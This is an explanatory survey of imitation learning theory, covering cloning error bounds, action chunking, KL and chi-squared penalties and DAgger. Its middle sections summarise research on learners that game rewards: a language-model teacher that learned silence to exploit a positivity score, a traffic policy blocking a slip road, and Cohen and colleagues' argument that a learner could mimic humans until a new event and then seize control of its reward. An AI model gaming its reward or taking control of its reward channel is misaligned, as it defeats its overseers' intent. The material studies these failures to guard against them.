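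A learner that copies this behaviour must still respond when x is not zero. Suppose it adds kx to v. At each step, x is multiplied by 1.5 + k in system 1 and by −0.875 + k in system 2. These factors are 2.375 apart, so for any k at least one has magnitude 1.1875 or more. In that system, a deviation of 0.001 grows past 5 in 50 steps. Ignoring x (k = 0) doesn't help, because the factor in system 1 is then 1.5. System 1 is stable on its own only because y pulls x back, and the copied action cancels that pull. In the full proof, the deviation in x begins with small errors in copying a more complicated part of the expert's behaviour.

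Richer policy classes can avoid the exponential growth of error in this construction. A policy with memory, for instance, could identify the system from how x responded to its last action. Policies that change abruptly with the state, or whose randomness varies with it, can also avoid the growth. In simulations of such a system, errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss, and the policy's results got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. But applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable on its own.

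If a system is unstable without the expert, like a broom balanced on a hand, a richer policy may not be enough to stop errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some such systems the loss grows at least in proportion to 2^T for any policy, even one with memory, if the state has enough dimensions. Better data can still help. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, ordinary cloning multiplies the error by a factor that grows only linearly with T.

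### Predicting several actions at once

A policy that uses action chunking predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has used action chunking, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). A common explanation for why it helps is that it shortens the task by reducing the number of decisions. Over 600 steps, a policy that executes ten actions at a time makes 60 decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong.

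Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues give a different reason, based on stability, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Within a chunk, the learner cannot react to its own deviations, which gives a stable system time to shrink them. Suppose a deviation left alone shrinks to 80% of its size at each step, but the learner's misguided response adds back 40%, so it grows by 20%. If the learner reacts at every step, the deviation is about 80 times as large after 24 steps. If the learner instead uses chunks of eight actions, and only the first action in each contains the misguided response, the deviation falls to 1.6% of its original size over the same 24 steps.

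Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough action chunks prevent error from growing exponentially when the system is stable on its own. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only sends target positions, which a fast low-level controller follows. For unstable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. On a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

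Chunking also prevents the robot from reacting when something unexpected happens. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether chunking's benefits come from reducing compounding error in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They suspected that chunking mainly makes up for the learner's lack of memory. A person demonstrating a task may pause before gripping an object, and a policy that receives only the last two camera images cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it may hover over the object indefinitely. A policy that commits to a sequence of actions is more likely to get past the pause.

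Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear. Each policy predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, policies succeeded most often when they executed an intermediate number of actions. Executing one action at a time worked best when the demonstrations came from automated experts whose choices depended only on what the policy could also observe. When the researchers gave the automated expert on the table-leg task human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg, longer sequences again worked better than single actions.

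They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. If chunking helps mainly by limiting this error, reducing it should make shorter sequences work better. With only 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden habits, executing four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that compounding error matters when data are scarce. But increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 had little effect on the best length. Three rounds of human-gated DAgger, in which an expert takes over where the learner fails, made no noticeable difference for policies trained on the expert with hidden habits, and shifted the advantage only slightly towards shorter sequences for the other policies.

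Giving the policy more past images had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, the best policies received 12 to 20 images, executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best two-image policy executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. A real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle showed a larger difference:

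| Past images | Two actions at a time | Eight actions at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the 90% result is compatible with a true success rate of 70% to 97%. A second real task, sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, showed the same pattern.

These results connect chunking to misspecification. A policy that receives two images cannot represent a person who relies on memory, no matter how many demonstrations it is trained on. The evidence against compounding error is narrower, since Zeng and colleagues tested it directly on only one simulated task. Zhang and colleagues found that longer sequences helped on a tool-hanging task even when the expert had no memory and the policy could observe everything. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the difference came from too little training data or from an expert that failed about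 30% of the time. Keeping only the expert's successful attempts could have made its behaviour appear to depend on hidden information.

Lazzati and colleagues, working at the same time, also concluded that chunking helps policies imitate the way human actions depend on the past. They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task, and tested a delayed policy, which chooses one action at every step but bases it on an older observation. On average it did at least as well as chunking. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions cannot explain the benefit. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action best.

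Lazzati and colleagues still think compounding error plays a role, because acting on older observations reduces it. They also say that a chunked policy is more robust because it behaves like a group of policies with different delays. In all their simulated and real tests, a chunked policy run with a random delay at each step performed as well as ordinary chunking.

### Growth rates compared

In the table, S is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrations, or of episodes if the learner can query the expert. The rates for Foster and colleagues assume a fixed policy class and up to 1 point per step.

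| Result | Setting | Growth with the horizon | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Cloning with an error rate of ε on the expert's states | Extra cost of at most T²ε | One mistake can spoil every remaining step |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Any learner, with or without queries | Loss proportional to S·T²/N in the worst case | The expert may act differently at each step, and the learner does not know how actions change the state |
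| Rajaraman and colleagues | Demonstrations from a deterministic expert, with known dynamics | Loss at most proportional to S·T^1.5/N | The learner knows how actions change the state |
| Foster and colleagues | Log-loss cloning of a deterministic expert | Loss at most proportional to T/N | The class contains the expert, and all steps share parameters |
| Foster and colleagues | Log-loss cloning of a partly random expert | Loss at most proportional to T/√N, apart from smaller terms | As above, but the expert's choices vary |
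| Rohatgi and colleagues | Log-loss cloning when no policy in the class matches the expert | Squared Hellinger distance can be the best achievable distance times a factor proportional to T | Training adds up a separate loss for each step |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions in a stable system | Error multiplied by at least a constant times 1.05^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling | The policy is smooth and has no memory, and the demonstrations do not identify the system |
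| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions in an unstable system | Error multiplied by at least a constant times 2^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling | The learner has only the expert's ordinary demonstrations |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions with widely spread demonstrations | Error multiplied by at most an amount proportional to T | The recordings cover the area around the expert's path, and the expert keeps the system stable |
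| Zhang and colleagues | Action chunking with continuous actions | No exponential growth | The system is stable by itself, and the chunks are long enough |

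## How a penalty goes wrong where the human gave no example

A cloned policy gets no information about the states it reaches by mistake, which is one reason its errors compound. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to recover from mistakes that no demonstration covers. A car that drifts onto the verge during training loses reward there, and if a steering action brings it back to the road, training makes that action more probable. An imitation penalty can interfere with this learning by pulling the policy toward a wrong action. It can also be too weak to prevent behaviour that no human would show.

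### How much the reward can correct

When α is very large, a penalty toward a reference policy makes the reward almost irrelevant. The learner becomes a copy of the cloned policy, including its errors, and the gap between its performance and the human's can again grow with the square of the horizon.

At moderate weights, the result depends on how much more the better action is worth. Suppose the car is on the verge and steering left would return it to the road. The reference policy was trained on no recordings from the verge and gives steering left a probability of 0.01. If steering left is worth 1 point more than the alternatives, the exponential formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty gives it a probability of only 8% at α = 0.455. The same weight led to an even split when the reference policy gave the better action a probability of 0.1. A car that steers left 8% of the time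 stays on the verge for 12 steps on average, compared with 100 under the reference policy and one with the human driver.

If steering left is worth 2 points more, its probability rises to 45%, and at 3 points more it rises to 88%. A long stay on the verge loses many points, so a learner with accurate action values will mostly steer left despite the reference policy. But accurate values are hard to get, because a learner that starts from the cloned policy steers left on only 1 in 100 of its steps on the verge and so needs many visits to learn what the action is worth.

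A penalty on recorded actions doesn't directly push the car towards the wrong actions on the verge, because the demonstrations contain no states from there. It may affect the car's actions there indirectly, since training a network on recorded states also changes its outputs in similar states. But if the reward depends only on arrival time and the verge is a good place to overtake, the penalty doesn't discourage the car from driving along it.

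### When the reference policy is confidently wrong

Many robot policies output a bell curve for each action, with a mean and a standard deviation that depend on the state. Rudner and colleagues found that the curve narrowed in unfamiliar states, which strengthens the penalty where it should be weaker. They used behavioral cloning to train a neural network on demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. The network's predicted variance was small along the demonstrated paths and fell to almost zero away from them, and it kept falling as training went on. The cloning loss measures the fit only in recorded states, so it doesn't keep the variance high anywhere else.

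This matters because the pull of the penalty depends on the variance. If the reference policy's curve has mean μ_ref and standard deviation σ_ref, the penalty pulls an action a toward the mean with a strength of

α · |a − μ_ref| / σ_ref².

Suppose α = 1 and an action is 0.1 away from the mean. The penalty's strength is 10 when σ_ref is 0.1 and 1,000 when σ_ref is 0.01. A reward that pulled the other way with a strength of 20 would outweigh the penalty in the first case and have almost no effect in the second. So the learner may follow the reference policy most closely in the states where that policy had the least human data to learn from.

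Rudner and colleagues tested whether the variance alone could cause harm by fixing the reference policy's mean at a level that earned 60% of the best possible score and changing only its variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the divergence and the gradients grew sharply, and the learner's score collapsed or improved more slowly. Still smaller variances made the numbers too large for the computer to represent.

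Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty still pulls at least as hard in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, when it should pull less. The cloned networks in the main experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Adding an entropy bonus to the cloning loss didn't prevent the collapse. An ensemble, which trains several networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, didn't fully prevent it either.

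Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every recorded one. With a single noise-free recording, the variance of the prediction for a new state is v(1 − c²), where v is the variance the model assumes without any data and c is the assumed correlation between the actions in the two states. This correlation falls from 1 toward 0 as the states become less alike. At c = 0.99 the variance is 2% of v, and at c = 0.1 it is 99% of v. The penalty is therefore strong near the demonstrations and weak far from them.

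With 25 demonstrations of opening the door, a learner with this reference policy reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many steps. A more telling comparison used reference policies that differed only in their variance. Their shared mean succeeded about 80% of the time by itself. The learner reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance but never exceeded 20% with the variance from networks, so the penalty left it far worse off than copying the mean would have.

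On a simulated running task, where the expert was another trained policy, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with 15. It added a moderate amount of training time. Each round took 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000 recorded steps, and 16 instead of 12 with 1,000. The policies in these experiments received measurements such as joint angles, and Rudner and colleagues left camera images to later work. The comparison of variances also covers only the door task.

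A reference policy doesn't have to be good everywhere to be useful. In the driving experiments, a penalty reduced collisions even though the reference policy usually failed to drive cleanly by itself. In the door task, the penalty did harm because the reference policy's predictions were both poor and extremely confident.

### When the reference policy is uncertain

When the imitation model represents its uncertainty more accurately, the penalty pulls the learner less strongly toward wrong actions but also gives it more freedom. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a capable learner could use this freedom to behave in ways the human never would while incurring very little penalty.

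The analysis uses an idealised imitator that no real computer could run. It starts with every policy a computer program could express and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length. As it observes the human's actions, it shifts weight to the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. The idealisation represents an imitator that reasons very carefully and prefers simple explanations.

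The programs with the most weight make the same predictions in familiar situations, but their predictions may differ in a new one, even if they have been identical so far. The imitator then has to give some probability to actions that the human would never take, because the recordings don't rule them out.

Penalizing a learner for diverging from such an imitator doesn't keep the learner close to the human. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose the human never swerves in some situation and the imitator, having little data, swerves with probability 0.005. The human's divergence from the imitator is 0.005, which is an excellent fit. A learner that also swerves with probability 0.005 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the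 human, because the human never swerves.

A probability of 0.005 can still be dangerous, because a learner that gains from swerving can raise it. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty for doing so can be small. For every program that predicts the human, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never occurred, both programs have predicted the recordings equally well, and the longer one has less weight only because of its length. If the extra instructions take n bits, the imitator gives programs of this kind at least 1/2ⁿ of its total weight, and a learner that makes the switch incurs a total penalty of at most n bits of divergence.

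The switch adds little divergence because the extra instructions are short. They have to detect the event, define the reward and search for actions that maximise it, but they don't have to list those actions. If the instructions took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). Averaged over a million steps, that is less than 0.001 nats per step.

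More demonstrations barely help. The limit on the penalty for switching depends on their number only because fewer simple events remain unprecedented as demonstrations accumulate. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

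This would not be a problem if the reward captured everything people want, but Cohen and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are therefore likely to be bad. Their main concern is a system that acts in the real world and secures its reward by taking control of how people provide it. In the narrow-road example, the equivalent is a car that drives like the human until the first hailstorm and then takes every bend as fast as the tyres allow.

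### How divergence adds up over an episode

The penalty for a whole episode is the sum of the penalties at each step:

KL(learner's episodes ‖ reference policy's episodes) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ],

where the average E is over episodes in which the learner acts. An episode's probability is a product of action probabilities and the probabilities with which the world responds. The world responds in the same way to both policies, so those factors cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

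The total determines how unusual the learner's behaviour can be. With a total of B nats, a learner can always do something that the reference policy would do once in e^B occasions. For B = 10 this is once in 22,026, and for B = 20 about once in 485 million. If the learner does it only half the time, 10 nats are enough for something that the reference policy would do once in about 2 billion occasions. An average of 0.05 nats per step adds up to 30 nats over a 600-step drive, enough for behaviour that has odds of about one in 10 trillion under the reference policy.

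The sum also doesn't limit when the learner diverges from the reference policy. Most of the divergence can come from a few steps that move the learner into an unusual pattern. If the reference policy tends to continue any pattern once it has started, as language models do, the remaining steps add almost nothing to the sum.

Other measures of distance can be worse than the KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any outcome. Raising the probability of a disaster from zero to 1% adds only 0.01 to this distance, but makes the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward become more probable, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the human.

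### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model that had only been trained to predict text. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the learner wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the reference policy. A separate small language model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the learner received that score as its reward after each reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

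A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the learner found a strategy that earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the learner learned nothing. The researchers instead built the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three learners with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the rest.

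The learners mostly learned to stay silent, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to say nothing if the teacher says nothing. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on its first few empty lines. By then the conversation had a pattern that Mixtral itself would continue, so further silence used little more. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so for more reward. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to move toward silence.

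When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget the same did not weaken the effect. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

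The experiment is convincing evidence that a learner can use a small budget to redirect a language model into a simple pattern. It is weaker evidence that the learner moved further from human behaviour than the budget suggests. That claim depends on an estimate by Cohen and colleagues, who doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The estimate is plausible, but they did not measure how often this happens.

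They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves out one part of the theory, in which policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because a short program can describe them as maximising reward. Silence is simple for a different reason. The theory concerns an imitator that nobody can build, and the failure they observed was rudeness rather than a loss of control.

### An imitator that asks for help

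As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. This imitator keeps only the more plausible candidate policies, instead of averaging over the candidates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining policies gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human what to do.

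Suppose two candidates remain. One steers left with probability 0.9 and holds straight with probability 0.1, while the other has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it steers left with probability 0.7, holds straight with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. On the verge, one candidate always steers left and the other always steers right, so both actions get zero and the imitator always asks for help.

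If the human's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A learner's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. The learner therefore can never take an action that the human would never take. The guarantee holds with any chosen level of confidence, but higher confidence requires keeping more candidates, which leads to more requests for help.

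The requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the total stays below a finite limit, however long the imitator runs. Every step where the probability of asking is 10% or more adds at least 0.001 to this total, so the number of such steps is finite.

Nobody has tested the proposal, because this imitator, like the averaging one, is impossible to compute exactly. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of candidates, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the human's policy might not resemble any network in the ensemble. They also accept that a learner kept this close to human behaviour may not perform as well as reinforcement learning could otherwise make it.

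### Rewards that are occasionally very wrong

A KL penalty would be unreliable even with a perfect copy of the human if the reward can be wrong by enormous amounts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true value and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error is light-tailed if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single extreme case can dominate an average.

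If the reward is heavy-tailed, a learner can get a high average reward by behaving exactly like the reference policy almost all the time and very rarely producing a response with a huge reward. Suppose the learner's reward exceeds t on a fraction 10/t of its responses, which raises its average reward by about 10 or more. The table gives the resulting divergence from the reference policy if that policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

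| Reward exceeded (t) | How often the learner exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, including in the standard set-up for language models, some policies achieve a given gain in reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference policy. If the huge rewards come from errors, true value stays at the reference policy's level. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper limit.

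Current reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found mostly bell-shaped distributions. They also searched for texts that one of the models would score unusually highly. The best scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

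Light-tailed errors do not by themselves prevent reward hacking, which Gao and colleagues still observed in the experiment described earlier. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that experiment were not independent of true value, and that the responses with the largest errors tended to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

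Putting upper and lower limits on the reward removes the problem of extreme errors, and many rewards already have them, such as +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. But limits can distort a reward whose extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, whose limited reward would not reflect the full size of huge gains and losses. Limits also don't affect the argument of Cohen and colleagues, which already assumes a bounded reward.

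### Penalising differences in visited states

A penalty on actions can stay small even when the actions lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a road has exits with no way back, and the human takes an exit on 1% of steps. A learner that doubles this to 2% has a divergence of only 0.004 nats per step while on the road. After 100 steps, the human is still on the road in 37% of drives and the learner in 13%.

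Laidlaw and colleagues used a task with this structure to prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. For any penalty weight and any divergence in a broad family, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference policy on proxy reward minus the penalty but earns less true reward. This holds for any positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward short of a perfect one.

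Their alternative compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often each pair of state and action occurs when it acts, with later steps counting slightly less. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref,

where μ_π and μ_ref are the two policies' frequencies and the sum runs over all pairs. It rises much faster than the KL divergence when the learner spends time in states that the reference policy rarely visits. On the two-state road, where the driver is at the edge on 1 step in 100, consider only how often each state occurs. A learner that is there on 1 step in 11 has a χ² of 0.66 and a KL divergence of 0.12. At half of all steps, the figures are 24.3 and 1.6.

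The resulting guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ),

with both gains relative to the reference policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy, and with r as the correlation between the two rewards. If r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. The guarantee requires that the learner never visits a state or takes an action that the reference policy never would. It therefore doesn't help a learner act well in new states, but gives it a reason to stay out of them. In some tasks, the right-hand side can't be positive for any policy, even though better policies exist.

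To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's. They used its confidence to estimate how much more often the learner visits each state, and subtracted a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. They tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The reference policies were clones of a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies, and an automatic insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

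| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, an automated car in the traffic task stopped and blocked the slip road, which let the cars on the motorway go faster and raised the average speed. Both penalties prevented this. The two penalties differed most in insulin dosing, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The improvement came from comparing states. Changing only the type of divergence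 made little difference, since a χ² penalty on actions did about as well as a KL penalty on actions.

The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because choosing the best weight required knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) raises this objection and also reports that learners trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues still visited states that the reference policy never reached, although the penalty there should have been extremely large. The classifier had received too few updates in each round to recognise those states, and training it more thoroughly made such visits much less frequent.

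Liu, Sun and Zheng then trained policies against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. These policies had higher worst-case scores than those trained with the earlier method across the five test environments. However, the researchers excluded from the scores any episode in which the policy reached a state that the reference policy never visits, and reported the frequency of these states separately. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the policy behaves where the human gave no example. In two of the environments the classifier found no such states, but it may have missed them.

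Preparing for the worst case can also make a policy too cautious. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this approach on a language model, with a different definition of which reward functions were plausible. The model's peak score on the held-out reward model was 0.79, well below the peaks for ordinary PPO and their own method.

Penalising visited states changes less than one might expect when a language model writes a single response. The state is all the text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the sum of the per-token divergences, with later tokens counting less if the task discounts them. The silent teacher's budget already limited a sum of this kind. The equality fails when the model talks to people or uses tools, because the replies it receives are partly random.

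Switching from KL to χ² may still help language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model five times with each penalty and had GPT-4o mini compare its responses with the original model's. With χ², GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's responses between 52% and 54% of the time. With KL, the median was similar at 51.5%, but one run got only 12% because the model had learned to exploit the reward.

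A penalty on visited states also inherits the reference policy's compounding errors. If a cloned driver often drifts onto the verge, its occupancy measure includes the verge, so a learner can spend just as much time there without penalty. Training the classifier on the human's recorded states instead would penalize time on the verge, but it would still not indicate which way to steer from there.

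## Asking the expert to label the learner's own states

A cloned policy fails in states missing from its recordings. Those states are hard to predict, but running the policy is a simple way to find them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in every state the learner reached, and trains on the answers. Ross and colleagues proposed it in 2011 as a remedy for distribution shift. Like behaviour cloning, it needs no reward.

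### The algorithm

DAgger starts with an empty dataset and repeats five steps for N rounds:

1. Choose β, the probability that the expert controls any given step in this round. The learner's current policy controls the other steps.
2. Run this mixture for several episodes and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, including those where the learner was in control.
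4. Add the labelled states to the dataset and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, exactly as in behaviour cloning.

After the last round, compare the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one.

β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round ordinary cloning. It can then drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The theory requires only that its average over the rounds approach zero. Leaving the expert some control early on keeps a poor learner from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

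Suppose the driver covers the two-state road twenty times in calm weather and never leaves the centre. The first round then produces 12,000 labelled states, all at the centre. The learner copies the driver perfectly there but has no labels for the edge, where it steers back one time in ten.

In the second round the learner drives twenty times, and the wind now pushes the car to the edge on 1 step in 100. Because the learner is slow to return, it spends about 1 step in 11 there. The driver labels all 12,000 steps, marking each of the roughly 1,100 at the edge "steer back". Twenty windy drives by the driver would have produced only about 120 such labels. If the retrained learner steers back 99 times in 100, it spends about as little time at the edge as the driver does.

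With β = 0.5 in the second round, the driver would have brought the car back sooner. The car would have spent 1 step in 56 at the edge, giving about 210 labels from there. Mixing therefore makes the drive safer but collects fewer examples of the states the learner handles badly.

### A bound that grows linearly

Let ε now be the learner's error rate on its own states instead of the expert's. The learner then makes Tε mistakes per episode on average. Moving the handover from learner to expert one step later at a time, as before, gives

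C(π) − C(π_E) = Σ E[ Q_E(s_t, a_t) − Q_E(s_t, a_E) ] ≤ Σ u·ε_t = uTε,

where s_t is the state the learner reaches at step t, a_t is its action there, and ε_t is the probability that this action is wrong. The recoverability, u, is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost.

With an error rate of 1% over 600 steps, the extra cost is at most 6 beside the flat verge, where u is 1, and at most 120 beside a soft verge, where u is 20. Beside the ditch, where u is 600, it is at most 3,600, which equals T²ε. The bound is therefore linear in T only if u stays fixed as the task gets longer. Ross and colleagues show that u does stay fixed when the expert's control makes disturbances fade at a steady rate. For example, if a disturbance shrinks to 90% of its size at each step, u is on the order of 10 steps, however long the drive is.

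DAgger's advantage over cloning has to come from making ε small on the learner's own states.

### Why retraining on all the data works

Each new policy visits different states from the one before, so the latest labels may not cover the states that a policy trained on them will visit. Ross and colleagues handle this with online learning theory. In each round, a program chooses a policy and then receives that policy's loss on the states it visited. The program's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss that the best single policy would have had on the same states. A method is called no-regret if its regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

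Retraining on everything collected so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Squared error for a linear controller has this property if training also penalises large weights, but a neural network's loss generally does not.

Suppose the learner's error rates in the first four rounds are 20%, 8%, 5% and 3%, an average of 9%. If one fixed policy could have matched 98% of the labels, the regret is 7 percentage points. If a fixed policy can still match 98% of the labels over many more rounds, the learner's average error rate approaches 2%. At least one round must be no worse than the average, so DAgger has found a policy whose error rate on the states it reaches itself, the ε in the linear bound, is about 2% or less.

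The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited episodes in each round. For the soft verge, this would be on the order of 12,000 rounds, whereas Ross and colleagues ran 20 in each of their experiments. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 2% in the example assumes that some available policy can fit nearly all the labels. Fitting them can be harder than fitting demonstrations, because they also cover recoveries from mistakes. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, simulated an object that a controller had to push to a target. The object became four times as heavy in one region, where the expert switched to a different linear rule. A cloned linear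 controller stayed out of that region and came to match the expert. DAgger's learner strayed into it, fit a single linear rule to labels from both regions, and never matched the expert.

A policy can also have low regret and still be bad. Laskey and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to a car passing three forks, with only two available policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the first fork, but one time in four the car skids right, and then right is correct at the other two forks. Always-left makes 0.5 mistakes per drive on average and always-right makes 1. If DAgger starts from a single demonstration, there is a 25% chance that the car skids in it and the labels are left, right, right. The learner then picks always-right, and every later drive produces the same three labels. Always-right has no regret because it is the better of the two policies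 on the roads it takes. Cloning would choose always-left after enough demonstrations. Starting DAgger from five demonstrations cuts the risk to about 1.6%.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that any particular round will produce a good policy, so the last policy may not be the one to keep. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) analyses a broader family of methods that includes DAgger and likewise returns the best policy in the sequence. A stronger result is possible when a change in policy has little effect on the training problem. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates this result using λ, the ratio of the training problem's sensitivity to policy changes to the curvature of the loss. If λ is below 1, the gap between round n's policy and the best policy for the same states shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(2(1−λ)).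 Over a hundred rounds, this bound falls to 1% of its starting value at λ = 0.5, but only to 40% at λ = 0.9.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways of training on the learner's own states. Forward training trains a separate policy for each step, in order, so a 600-step drive would need 600 policies. The policy for step 12 learns from the states that the first eleven policies lead to. SMILe starts with the expert in control and adds a new policy to a random mixture in each round. With a mixing rate of 0.1, the expert's share falls to 12% after 20 rounds, and the final mixture leaves the expert out. But the mixture still contains the poor policies from early rounds, and any of them may choose the next action.

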